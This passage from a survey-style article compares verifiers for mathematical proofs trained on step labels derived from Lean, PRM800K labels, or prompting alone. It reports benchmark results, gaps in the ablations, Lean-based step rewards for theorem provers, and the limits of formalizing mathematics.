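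3. Another model call discards or repairs proofs that failed only because of the code, and checks that the sentences match it.

The resulting dataset has 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps. The verifier reads only the sentences. For each proof, 70% of the verifier's reward depends on the step labels and 30% on the overall verdict. The table compares this verifier with one trained the same way on PRM800K's human labels and with frontier models given only instructions. IMO-GradingBench contains human-graded olympiad proofs.

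| Verifier | Hard2Verify, whole solutions | IMO-GradingBench | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 37.1% | 53.8% | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on PRM800K | 63.1% | 57.0% | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-4B trained on Lean's labels | 72.8% | 66.4% | 74.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 85.5% | 83.2% | 79.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, prompted | 86.0% | 85.4% | 84.7 |

Step labels from proofs greatly improved a small verifier's judgement of proofs, but the prompted frontier models were still 13 to 19 points ahead on the two proof benchmarks. The small verifier was also only slightly better than random at choosing among 16 candidate proofs for each olympiad problem, picking a correct one 35.9% of the time compared with 32.4%. Some of its labels are doubtful too. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 30 steps labelled wrong from each of the two most common kinds of error, and judged 13 of each 30 to be sound.

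None of this work includes the experiment that would settle the objection. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not train a verifier on the same proofs with only the overall verdicts as labels, so their results cannot separate the value of step labels from the value of training on proofs at all. DeepSeek and NVIDIA did not train a version with step labels. The makers of the closed models don't publish their training methods, so step supervision may have contributed to what looks like those models' own judgement.

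### Computer-checked proofs

If a policy writes its proof in Lean, no learned verifier is needed to check it. Lean accepts or rejects the whole proof and also reports where it fails, so the exact outcome check provides step labels with almost no extra work. Most other tests of step labels don't separate the labels' value from the errors of the PRM that supplies them, but Lean's labels don't have those errors.

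Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, trained two 7B provers with the whole-proof check alone and with added rewards for each step. In a failed proof, each step before the first error got a penalty of 0.05, and the faulty step and every step after it got a penalty of 0.1. Across eight comparisons, covering both provers on two benchmarks with 32 and 64 attempts per theorem, the step rewards added between 0 and 1.4 percentage points, with an average of 0.9. These gains are small, and several are within the variation between runs. Removing the first-error rule lowered all four results checked for one prover, which makes sense because a Lean proof with an error is invalid whatever follows.

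Lean can check whether a proof step is valid, but not whether it brings the proof closer to completion. *VERITAS* (2026) tested how much the parts of a proof-search system contribute when Lean does the checking. The system's critic agent lowered the cost of the search by 29% with one model and 21% with another. Without Lean's error messages and the rejected attempts, the system proved four fewer theorems with Claude Haiku 5.5 and five fewer with GPT-6 Luna. Detailed feedback on steps still helped these 2026 models find proofs, though the feedback came from Lean rather than a PRM.

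Most mathematics is still written in ordinary language, and formal checking covers only what someone has translated into formal language. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues say that translation takes experts, and Sun notes that it depends on human-built libraries of formal mathematics. Both limits should matter less as models get better at writing Lean. For the Lean-labelled dataset, Claude models wrote 6,370 formal proofs that compiled after at most one repair each, although the theorem statements were already in formal language. A model still had to compare the prose and Lean versions to confirm that the argument was the same.
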